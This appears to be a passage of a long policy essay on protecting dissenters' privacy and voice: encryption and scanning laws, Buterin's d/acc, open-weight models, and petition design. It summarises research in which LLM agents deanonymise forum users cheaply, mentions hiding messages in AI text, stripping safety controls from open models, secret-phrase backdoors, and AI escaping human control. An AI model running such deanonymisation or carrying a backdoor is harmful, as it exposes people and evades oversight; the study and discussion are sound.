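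The same method could prove that she is an adult or a resident of a town. Its weakest point is the issuer, which could refuse credentials to known troublemakers or secretly give a million credentials to its own bots. Adler and colleagues therefore favor having several issuers, although a person might then collect more than one credential.

| Tool | Hides | Leaves exposed | Whom users must trust |
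|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Content | Contacts, timing, often location | Makers of the app and the phone |
| Tor and mix networks | Contacts, internet address | The fact of using them | Enough honest relays |
| Personhood credentials | Name | Anything the holder writes | Issuers and the maker of the phone |

### Reading the message on the device

Encryption protects a message only between devices, so the simplest way around it is to read the message on one of them. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compute a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it and check it against a list of known abuse images. After about thirty matches, Apple employees would look at the pictures. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless images with matching fingerprints, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

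*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts a 2021 argument by a group of security researchers that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Users can't tell which files are on the list being scanned for, because they see only fingerprints. A government that added a protest poster to the list could find everyone who had saved a copy without breaking the encryption.

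AI assistants create the same vulnerability without a police order. Microsoft's Recall, announced in 2024, regularly takes pictures of a computer's screen so the owner can search them later. After heavy criticism, Microsoft made Recall optional and encrypted the pictures, but Signal still blocked Windows from capturing its chats in 2025. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, has warned that assistants that book tickets or answer messages need access to nearly everything on a device and often send that data elsewhere for processing.

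A dissenter can refuse to use an assistant that reports what it records, but her friends may still use one. If each member of a twenty-person group independently has a 5% chance of using one, the chance that at least one member does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

### Identifying anonymous authors

Madison and Alexander Hamilton published the *Federalist* essays under a shared pseudonym, and scholars argued for more than a century about who wrote which. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace attributed the twelve disputed essays to Madison by counting common words such as "upon", which Hamilton used far more often. The work took them years, with only two serious candidates to compare.

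Language models can now search thousands of candidates for the person behind an anonymous account, relying mainly on what that person says. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real names on LinkedIn. An AI model removed names, links and usernames, leaving details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

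They also tried it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent appears to have correctly identified nine of the 33 people who had discussed their past research, and to have misidentified two others.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a four-step process. A model summarizes what each account reveals, software finds the most similar profiles, a stronger model picks the best match, and a final step scores confidence in that match. The attacker can then keep only the guesses with the highest scores. In the table, precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right.

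| Task | Candidates | Precision | People correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 99% | 45% |
| Match film fans across Reddit forums | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 10,000 | 99% | About a third |

An older method that compared lists of attributes matched 0.1% of people in the first task and almost nobody in the others. Having the model reason for longer raised the share of people it matched in the first task from 36% to 45%, so stronger models will probably do better.

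These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident, because people who link their accounts to their real names have little reason to hide. The danger also depends heavily on how much people write. In the film test, at 90% precision, the attack matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

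Even so, the low cost removes much of the protection that obscurity used to give. At $1 to $4 each, a government could investigate 100,000 anonymous critics for at most $400,000. At 90% precision, one in ten of the names it produced would be wrong, but that might not deter a government that wanted to frighten everyone.

Disguising one's writing style helps little when a mention of a job or hometown can identify the writer. Website owners can limit bulk copying of posts, and AI companies can set their models to refuse requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will work, since each step looks like ordinary summarizing or searching. Frequently changing pseudonyms works better because it leaves less material under each name to match, but followers can't tell whether a new name belongs to someone they trust. Personhood credentials could make identification easier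 by tying each person to one lasting pseudonym per forum. Designers could let pseudonyms expire every month and let holders prove a good record without revealing their old names.

### Ten million false alarms a day

Suppose software scans 10 billion messages a day for abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, or about 10 million. If one message in a million contains abuse and the software catches 90% of those, it correctly flags 9,000, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Checking every flagged message for thirty seconds would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

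A false alarm can be serious for the person flagged. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. Police investigated the father and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

Scanning messages for known images is much more accurate than guessing whether an adult in a conversation is grooming a child. With one false alarm per 10 million messages, scanning 10 billion messages a day would produce only 1,000 false alarms. AI could also check the flagged messages. If a less accurate scanner produced 10 million false alarms a day and a second system correctly cleared 99% of them, 100,000 would remain.

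Dissenters shouldn't rely too heavily on the argument that monitoring private messages produces false alarms, because it will weaken as AI improves. The argument also assumes that the authorities are looking for the right thing, so it wouldn't count against software that detected criticism of the government without error.

### The case for scanning

Reports of newly created child sexual abuse material rose more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming rose twelvefold, according to European Commission figures cited in CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Voluntary scanning has helped police find and rescue children. When its legal basis was about to lapse in March 2026, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol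 fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection group, believes that matching known images is effective and compatible with privacy.

The British government also argues that because a judge can authorize police to search a suspect's home, car or parcels, there is no reason to treat messages differently. Many people who value privacy would accept that principle.

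But the comparison leaves out the work involved in searching a home, which takes officers and a warrant, so police search relatively few. Scanning covers everybody at once and removes the practical limit that protected the abolitionists' letters. Police who suspect someone can instead get a warrant to hack that person's phone, send an undercover officer into a group, or follow up a report from one of its members. They would miss some abusers whom scanning would catch, and some children would suffer as a result. A designer who rejects general scanning should admit this serious harm and pay for more investigators.

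Targeted hacking may not stay expensive. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models let attackers tailor attacks to individual users cheaply. A warrant system designed for a few hundred suspects could then cover millions, so the law should require a judge to approve each warrant and also cap the total number.

### The law in late 2026

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent EU law on child abuse material, which opponents call "Chat Control", included scanning encrypted messages. Meanwhile, a temporary law let companies scan voluntarily. The temporary law lapsed in April 2026 after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). In July, Parliament and the member states allowed voluntary scanning again until April 2028.

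The new version exempts any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). The words "will be" matter because on-device scanning happens before encryption. The law also requires a person to confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.

Negotiators had not settled the permanent law by early December. The member states wanted to permanently allow companies to scan everyone's unencrypted messages. Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of suspects and with a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from scanning. A leak on December 1 showed that Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, had proposed dropping the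 explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning on devices, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on December 8.

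Britain's dispute with Apple concerns stored data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple can't open it. The government sent Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to remain able to help investigators, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government later narrowed its demand to users in Britain, and that Apple challenged that too. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that people elsewhere could still turn the feature on in late November 2026.

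For almost two years British officials refused to confirm that the government had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed the notice's existence on November 19, 2026, but will not consider until 2027 whether it was lawful, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Weingast's model requires citizens to unite against a breach, which they can't do if the government keeps it secret.

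Neither the EU nor Britain gives people a general statutory right to encryption. The preamble to the EU's temporary law says that nothing in it should be read as weakening encryption, but other laws could still weaken it. In 2024 a German ministry drafted a law requiring messaging services to offer end-to-end encryption, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to establishing a right that year, when it ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* that making Telegram help decrypt everyone's end-to-end encrypted messages would violate the right to private life. By then Russia had left the human rights convention and could ignore the ruling.

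Chinese law requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt messages. In cases involving serious offenses, India can order large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message without revealing its contents. The Indian rule could be just as dangerous for an anonymous pamphleteer.

### What mathematics secures and who has to cooperate

If two people have the right keys and devices that haven't been compromised, nobody else, however powerful, can read the messages they send each other. This security depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly, so it could fail later. A government that stores encrypted messages today might be able to read them in twenty years with better computers, which is a good reason to adopt stronger encryption early and delete old messages.

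Senders can even hide that a message exists. In 2022, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed how to conceal a message inside AI-generated text so that the text's statistics match those of ordinary output. This helps only where many people also send AI-generated text with nothing hidden in it.

The enforcement test also has to cover the other companies that private communication depends on. Phone makers must refuse to install scanners, operating system companies must let users keep assistants out of private chats, app stores must carry encrypted apps, and network operators must let the traffic through. Companies that refuse a government's demands can be fined or lose access to a whole market. Apple gave up a security feature in Britain and kept selling phones there. In 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on government orders.

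If there are many rival states, a dissenter may be able to get a phone or an app from a country that has no reason to help her government, but only if she can install foreign software without drawing attention. In a leading state with working checks on government power, judges can limit the scanning of private communication, but only if someone outside the government knows about it. Institutional designers should therefore ban indefinite secrecy about orders that affect whole populations and let outside experts compare the software on people's phones with a published version.

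An unchecked group that controlled chips, operating systems and networks could monitor private communication without breaking any encryption. It could sell only devices that report to it and arrest anyone who owned another kind. The same would be true if AI systems ran the devices without human control. Dissenters would have to meet in person with no devices nearby, and even that could expose them, because it would be easy to notice twenty phones going silent at the same hour.

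## Building defensive technology and keeping it in many hands

Dissenters who can't trust the companies behind their phones can try to depend on fewer such companies. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together), has built a program called d/acc around that idea. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to favor those that work without a central authority. He introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025).

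### Why easy defense helps small groups

Buterin's favorite example is Switzerland, where mountains helped self-governing cantons survive among stronger neighbors. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long lived beyond the reach of lowland states. The open Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and he thinks its politics were much harsher. Where attack is easy, someone can offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently.

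He also argues that decentralized groups are bad at punishing people. He once proposed letting participants in an Ethereum funding experiment pay to take money away from projects they disliked, and many of them hated the idea. A community that can shield itself from a harm doesn't have to agree on whom to blame for it. Faster vaccines, for example, leave less reason to punish people who spread a disease. For dissenters, this may be the best argument for d/acc, because a government that feels safe has less excuse for laws like those that silenced abolitionists in the 1790s.

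How much defensive advantage a minority needs depends on its size. Suppose each dollar of defense cancels r dollars of attack. A group that spends D can hold out against an opponent that spends A if

rD > A

A minority with 1% of its opponent's budget therefore needs r above 100. Encryption easily meets that standard, but armed defense doesn't, since an old military rule of thumb gives a dug-in defender only about a three-to-one advantage. So d/acc could protect a small sect's messages much better than its land.

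The program covers four kinds of defense. Biological defense includes air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that local clinics could make from published instructions. Physical defense mostly means infrastructure that keeps working when distant suppliers fail, such as solar panels with batteries. Cyber defense deals with attacks that everyone recognizes as attacks, such as theft from a digital wallet. Information defense deals with rumors and propaganda, where people often disagree about who the attacker is.

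### Liability and a pause switch

Buterin found critics from AI safety the most persuasive. They pointed out that building all these defenses might take half a century, while superintelligence might arrive in six years. In his 2025 essay, he therefore considers two ways to gain time.

The first is legal liability. Buterin would start by holding users liable, since they decide what an AI system does, and then add the companies that host or build it, since they can afford damages. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give laboratories and data centers a strong reason to improve their security. But a volunteer who hosts a banned newspaper on a server at home couldn't risk such a claim, and would probably rent space from a large cloud company instead. An exemption for small operators would avoid this. Liability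 would also do little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

If liability weren't enough, he would add a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every machine, so nobody could approve just some of them. Consumer computers would be exempt.

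The all-or-nothing design of a global off switch protects dissenters, even though the switch seems at odds with decentralization. Nobody could use it to shut down just one newspaper or country, and small groups with laptops would lose less than anyone else. However, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign, or demand concessions for signing. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of refusing without good reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 6% a year.

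If a military secretly kept 1% of the world's computing power outside the scheme, it would have a tenth of what was still running after a 90% cut, and possibly all of it after a 99% cut. The switch therefore fits a decentralizing program only if rival powers can check one another's data centers. Buterin calls both proposals "temporary stopgaps" because he expects a laptop to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

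### Publishing from many places at once

A group can publish a banned pamphlet on IPFS, a network that gives each file an address calculated from its contents. Anyone with a copy can share it, and the reader's software can check that nobody has changed a word. If a censor has a 90% chance of removing any one copy, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of fifty independent copies survives.

Those copies aren't independent if they all sit on servers rented from the same few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). If all fifty copies were on those three companies' servers, three orders could remove them. Volunteers who keep copies on their own machines in several countries avoid this problem, and an old laptop powered by a solar panel can store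 a library of pamphlets.

Readers still need a connection, and phones can provide one by passing messages directly to each other over Bluetooth. Some Hong Kong protesters did this in 2019 with an app called Bridgefy, but researchers later showed that attackers could read its messages and track its users. Dissenters also need money, and cryptocurrency lets them receive donations after a bank closes their account. Most blockchains are public, though, so donors need other tools to hide who they are.

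### Running a model at home

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives a minority an assistant that no company can monitor or withdraw. It could translate a pamphlet, summarize a new law or check an anonymous essay for details that might identify its writer.

Buterin describes using such models himself in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). On an expensive laptop, a model with 35 billion parameters wrote a working game of Snake on its first attempt. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the real figure is 2,768 km. When it couldn't write a difficult piece of cryptographic code, he used Anthropic's Claude, which succeeded at once. He suggests that friends who can't afford such a laptop buy one powerful machine together.

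The largest open-weight models need far more hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, Buterin's model takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on his laptop's graphics card, while Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need nearly sixty such cards. A middle option is hardware that can run a fast model near the frontier, which a developer who blogs as jyn estimates would cost roughly $5,000–15,000. Many congregations could afford that.

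Independent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own tests suggested only two. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes them harder to train for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months).

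Someone with a single consumer graphics card is further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for such cards catch up with the frontier within a year. If AI research sped up, even a constant delay would become a much bigger handicap, as it would for a company trailing a competitor.

The supply of new open-weight models could also stop. The leading ones in 2026 came from Chinese companies, which could keep future models private. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that one of them, GLM-5.2, might have learned from the outputs of American models without permission. If so, American companies could widen the gap by blocking the copying. A model already on someone's computer would keep working but fall further behind every month.

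A model whose parameters are public might also contain a hidden backdoor, which is hard to rule out because developers rarely release everything they used to train it. Comparing answers from models made in rival countries would catch some problems, but it could miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

### Guaranteed access to a capable adviser

Buterin still finds local models far too weak for difficult work. A minority preparing a court case or developing an unfamiliar moral argument would want the best model available, which probably runs in someone else's data center. The law could guarantee every adult some use of the models that officials and large companies use, and forbid providers from cutting people off for their opinions.

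The guarantee would do little for dissenters if providers could report their questions. Buterin proposes several layers of protection. A local model removes personal details from a question before sending it. A mix network hides where the question came from, and a cryptographic payment proves that someone paid without showing who. The powerful model runs inside secure hardware that is supposed to stop even the data center's owner from reading the conversation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working prototype of this last layer built on Nvidia and AMD chips. Users still have to trust the chipmakers, and Buterin warns that attackers often break such hardware.

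Anonymity also makes discrimination harder, because a provider can't refuse a dissident if it doesn't know who she is. But it conflicts with efforts to prevent misuse. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software flaws. A reasonable compromise would require registration only for dangerous abilities and let everyone else stay anonymous if they paid a deposit, which they would lose if they abused the service.

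Very few companies could supply this guarantee. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, and Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that Google has about a quarter, mostly on chips it designed itself, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. The leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a public fund could rent some of the rest.

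The size of the guarantee matters as well. Suppose the law divided 1% of all AI computing power equally among everyone alive. A movement with one supporter in 10,000 people could then pool a millionth of the total, while Google would have 250,000 times as much. The movement's share might be plenty for drafting a petition, since an opponent's extra computers don't make a good argument worse, but it would be far too small for a contest of surveillance or mass persuasion.

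### Whether defenders gain

Software security provides the best evidence so far on whether AI favors defenders. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, and sent repairs to hundreds of millions of users. By May, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), better models and methods for using them had transformed this work within a few months. Dissenters benefited without paying anything, because the Tor Browser, which many of them use to hide their location, is built on Firefox.

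AI has also helped attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before every user receives the update, so an attacker can study a repair to work out what was broken. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The main difficulty for defenders is therefore now getting repairs onto people's devices quickly, rather than finding flaws. This puts dissidents at greater risk if their phones are too old to receive updates.

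Defenders also have to be thorough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its developers fix 95. If attackers have a 20% chance of finding each of the other five, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 99 would reduce that to 20%.

Defenders get a head start if they have the best closed models and attackers have only open ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lead at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. But the same gap that gives Mozilla time to repair Firefox also leaves minorities who rely on open models with weaker tools than their governments have. Guaranteed, private access to closed models would ease that conflict, which is a good reason not to rely on open weights alone.

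### Arming destructive people

Open-weight models help people who want to argue, but they also help people who want to cause mass harm. Users can remove a model's safety controls, and AISI stresses that nobody can recall a model after release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models. Biological misuse is more worrying than the Firefox attacks because protecting people against a new virus takes longer than updating a browser.

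Developers could delay releases until defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety checks with security partners. Two weeks may be enough to patch a browser but not to equip hospitals or improve the air in schools. Developers could also try to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, though it is uncertain how reliably this would work. Moral movements would lose very little, since hardly any of them need help with pathogens. If leaving out the data doesn't work, the case for releasing the weights of the most capable models becomes much weaker, and minorities would have to depend more on guaranteed access to closed models.

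### When small groups become the problem

Decentralized systems also tend to recentralize. Anyone can run an email server in principle, but Buterin notes that the fight against spam left a few large companies in control. Matthew Clifford's newsletter *Thoughts in Between* argues that most people choose whichever service is easiest, and that a state can readily co-opt the company providing it. Deliberate effort can help. A program called Prysm once ran on more than 70% of the computers that maintain the Ethereum network, and a campaign by the Ethereum community cut that share to below 45%. Buterin doubts that a similar effort could keep several superintelligent AI systems evenly matched, because the strongest might improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up.

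Even successful decentralization can hurt dissenters. Buterin admits that distance from central power lets local strongmen steal and oppress. In his own example, the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to let women vote in cantonal matters until 1990, when the federal supreme court overruled it. If the canton had been free to defy the court, its women would have had to wait longer for the vote. Designers should therefore give individuals their own phones, money and AI advisers, rather than leaving community leaders in control of them all.

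Information defense carries a different danger, because a government can call any unwelcome idea an attack. Buterin admires Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to posts when users who normally disagree both find a correction helpful. This works well against hoaxes, but a note condemning slavery in 1780 would have struggled to win approval from both sides, because almost no politicians on either side opposed the slave trade. Community Notes at least leaves the original post visible. Buterin also wants people to choose among scam filters built on different values. A dissenter's neighbors could then hear from her if they wanted to, whereas a single nationwide filter could block her ideas entirely.

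### Who has to keep supplying the tools

| Tool | What dissenters can do themselves | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing network | Keep and share copies | Phones, connections and a little electricity |
| Model at home | Run it without permission | New chips, new models and steady power |
| Remote adviser | Hide who is asking | A willing cloud company, its chip suppliers and a large power supply |

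Chipmakers have the most influence over the first two tools. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chipmakers lose nothing by selling some chips to the public while consumers pay well, but data centers might one day outbid consumers for nearly every chip. Dissenters would then lose their supply even if nobody meant to silence them. A law could reserve some production for ordinary buyers, but chipmakers would obey only if the penalty exceeded what data centers were offering. Electricity is less of a problem for a laptop than for a server big enough to run Kimi K3, because the server might use as much as several homes and attract the power company's attention.

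If there are many rival powers, dissenters have a good chance of finding a foreign supplier. Rivalry also gives companies that trail the leaders a reason to release their models, since free models attract users. In a leading state with working checks, a court could order a cloud company to restore a customer's access, and fines could make refusal expensive. But without pressure from competitors, such a state might stop publishing its best models.

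An unchecked group could immediately shut down remote AI services and stop chip sales to the public. It would find it harder to confiscate computers that people already owned, and these might run for another five or ten years. If AI systems escaped human control, old laptops would offer even less protection, and any useful defenses would have to be in place beforehand. Minorities therefore have good reason to acquire hardware, copies of AI models and repair skills while they can still buy the parts.

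## Giving petitions and protests a guaranteed effect

A minority with its own computers can write an excellent petition, but it can't make an official read it. In the 1830s, American abolitionists sent Congress 130,000 petitions in a single year, and the House of Representatives refused to consider them.

### The gag rule

In May 1836 the US House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without reading, printing or debating it. The resolution, quoted in DocsTeach's *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams Holding the Gag Rule Unconstitutional*, ordered that "no further action whatever shall be had thereon". DocsTeach explains that petitions were then set aside automatically, without any member having to propose it. From 1840 the House refused even to accept antislavery petitions.

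The First Amendment protects the right to petition, and abolitionists could still write, sign and send whatever petitions they liked, but the House had removed its own duty to consider them. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution doesn't require policymakers to listen or respond. A designer therefore has to include a right to be answered in addition to the right to speak.

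The petitioners had a determined ally in John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented Massachusetts in the House and kept trying to read their petitions aloud. In 1842 he presented one, supposedly from a group of Georgians, that asked the House to remove him as chairman of its foreign affairs committee. Historians doubt that the petition was genuine. Adams used it to draw proslavery members into a long argument about slavery, as the U.S. House of Representatives recounts. A motion to censure him failed when the House voted 106 to 93 to set it aside.

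The House repealed the rule in 1844 by 108 votes to 80, after northern Democrats had begun to abandon it, according to *Gag Rule in Congress* (Gruberg 2009). The National Archives attributes the change to northern congressmen who came to agree with Adams that stifling petitions was wrong, regardless of one's views on slavery. The rule had threatened a right that their own voters valued, which made it easier for them to unite against it, as Weingast's model requires. A procedure that drew less attention might have lasted longer. The Senate rejected a gag rule but used what Gigafact (2021) describes as a complex delaying procedure to keep petitions from being heard. Even after 1844, the House only had to receive the petitions, and slavery ended only after a civil war.

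### What each design obliges officials to do

| Design | What officials must do | What a very small minority gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reply | Publish reasons | Reasons, if it can reach the threshold |
| Mandatory debate | Take up the proposal in parliament | A hearing, if it can reach the threshold |
| Binding referendum | Obey the result | Publicity, then usually defeat |
| Citizens' assembly | Respond to people chosen by lot | A chance to persuade people with time to listen |
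| Independent advocate | Deal with someone whose job is to press the case | A permanent voice, until the government abolishes it |

The European Citizens' Initiative is a well-documented example of a right to a reply. At least seven organizers from seven different EU countries have a year to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. If they succeed, the European Commission must meet them, Parliament holds a public hearing, and the Commission publishes its decision with reasons, though it doesn't have to propose a law. *From Petition to Policy* (Brandt, 2026) concludes from the EU courts' rulings that citizens have a right to be heard but no right to legislation.

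The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026) counted 14 successful initiatives by February 2026, which together collected 17.8 million signatures. The organizers of another initiative, on the EU's agreement with Israel, submitted it in November after authorities verified the signatures, according to the European Commission (2026). Most initiatives fall far short of a million signatures. citizens-initiative.eu's *Ongoing ECIs* (2026) lists 128 initiatives, including a proposal to ban biometric mass surveillance that collected 78,092 signatures.

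Successful initiatives have had mixed results. Brandt found that the first ten had most influence when they fitted what the Commission already wanted. A campaign for a right to water helped keep water services out of a directive on public contracts that legislators were already negotiating. Campaigners against cages for farm animals won a promise of a bill by the end of 2023, but the Commission missed its deadline and they sued. More than 1.7 million people signed an initiative against funding research that involves human embryos, but the Commission refused it entirely. It also refused all nine proposals in Minority SafePack, an initiative for Europe's national and linguistic minorities, although the European Parliament had supported the proposals. The European Free Alliance's *A heavy blow to direct democracy* describes the Commission's later refusal of an initiative on national regions.

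That is a poor record for moral dissent, which by definition doesn't fit what the authorities already want. The threshold of one million signatures is another obstacle. If 1 person in 10,000 holds a view, it has about 45,000 supporters among the EU's 450 million people. Even if they all signed, they would need about 955,000 more signatures from people who don't share their view.

Mandatory debate works best for causes that the public accepts before its leaders do. In Finland, parliament must consider a bill that gets 50,000 signatures. About 167,000 people signed a bill to legalize same-sex marriage, and parliament passed it in 2014 by 105 votes to 92, against the advice of its legal affairs committee.

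Referendums suit even larger groups. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a binding vote on a constitutional amendment. Opponents of factory farming forced such a vote in 2022 and lost, with about 37% in favor, but their argument got a national hearing. In 2009, however, the same procedure let 57.5% of voters ban new minarets, which are important to the country's small Muslim minority. A designer who wants to protect minorities should be wary of binding votes on what minorities may do.

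A citizens' assembly gives a few dozen or a few hundred people, chosen by lot, time to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended much freer access to abortion, and two-thirds of voters then voted to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate convention had less success. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government then weakened many of them.

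Selection by lot doesn't guarantee a seat to a tiny group. An assembly of 100 has a 63% chance of including someone who holds a view that 1% of people hold, but only a 1% chance if 1 in 10,000 people hold it. Such a group needs the right to put a question to the assembly and present its own evidence. The German-speaking region of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, comes close to this. Any proposal with 100 supporters can compete for a place on the agenda of its permanent system of assemblies.

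An independent advocate would be required to do what Adams chose to do. She could demand documents, question ministers and reject a reply that avoided the petitioners' main argument. She might not believe that argument, and Mill would have thought this a serious weakness, so each group should be able to choose its own speaker for hearings. Governments can also abolish or weaken the advocate's post. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but a new constitution reduced the post to a deputy with far fewer powers from 2012.

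A designer could combine these methods by making the duty grow with support:

1. A petition with 1,000 signatures gets a written answer to its main argument, and the advocate can send back an evasive one.
2. A lottery among those petitions decides which ones get a full hearing before a citizens' assembly.
3. Parliament must hold a recorded vote on anything the assembly recommends.

The lottery is the part of the scheme that helps small minorities most, because an unpopular petition has the same chance as a popular one. With 500 petitions and 20 hearings a year, each petition has a 4% chance of being heard. A group that petitioned once a year for twenty years would have a 56% chance of at least one hearing. The scheme guarantees attention, but the minority still has to persuade the people who make the decision.

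### When machines write the petitions

Low thresholds are easy to reach with forged signatures. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that New York's attorney general found 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, at about 50 cents each. A single college student submitted another 7.7 million opposing the repeal.

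The broadband industry hired firms to collect supporters' names for its net neutrality campaign, and some of those firms fabricated people's consent. Three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, but investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, by Farrell and Schneier (2021), points out that investigators caught this scheme because it was crude. AI could make such schemes harder to catch by making each letter different.

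A California case from 2025 may be an early example. The air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area, which usually received only a handful of comments on a proposal, was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. Staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages in their names, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5.

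Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 messages were forged, and nobody has established how the campaign used AI. CiviClick denies sending messages without consent. The board had other reasons for caution, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, as Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes.

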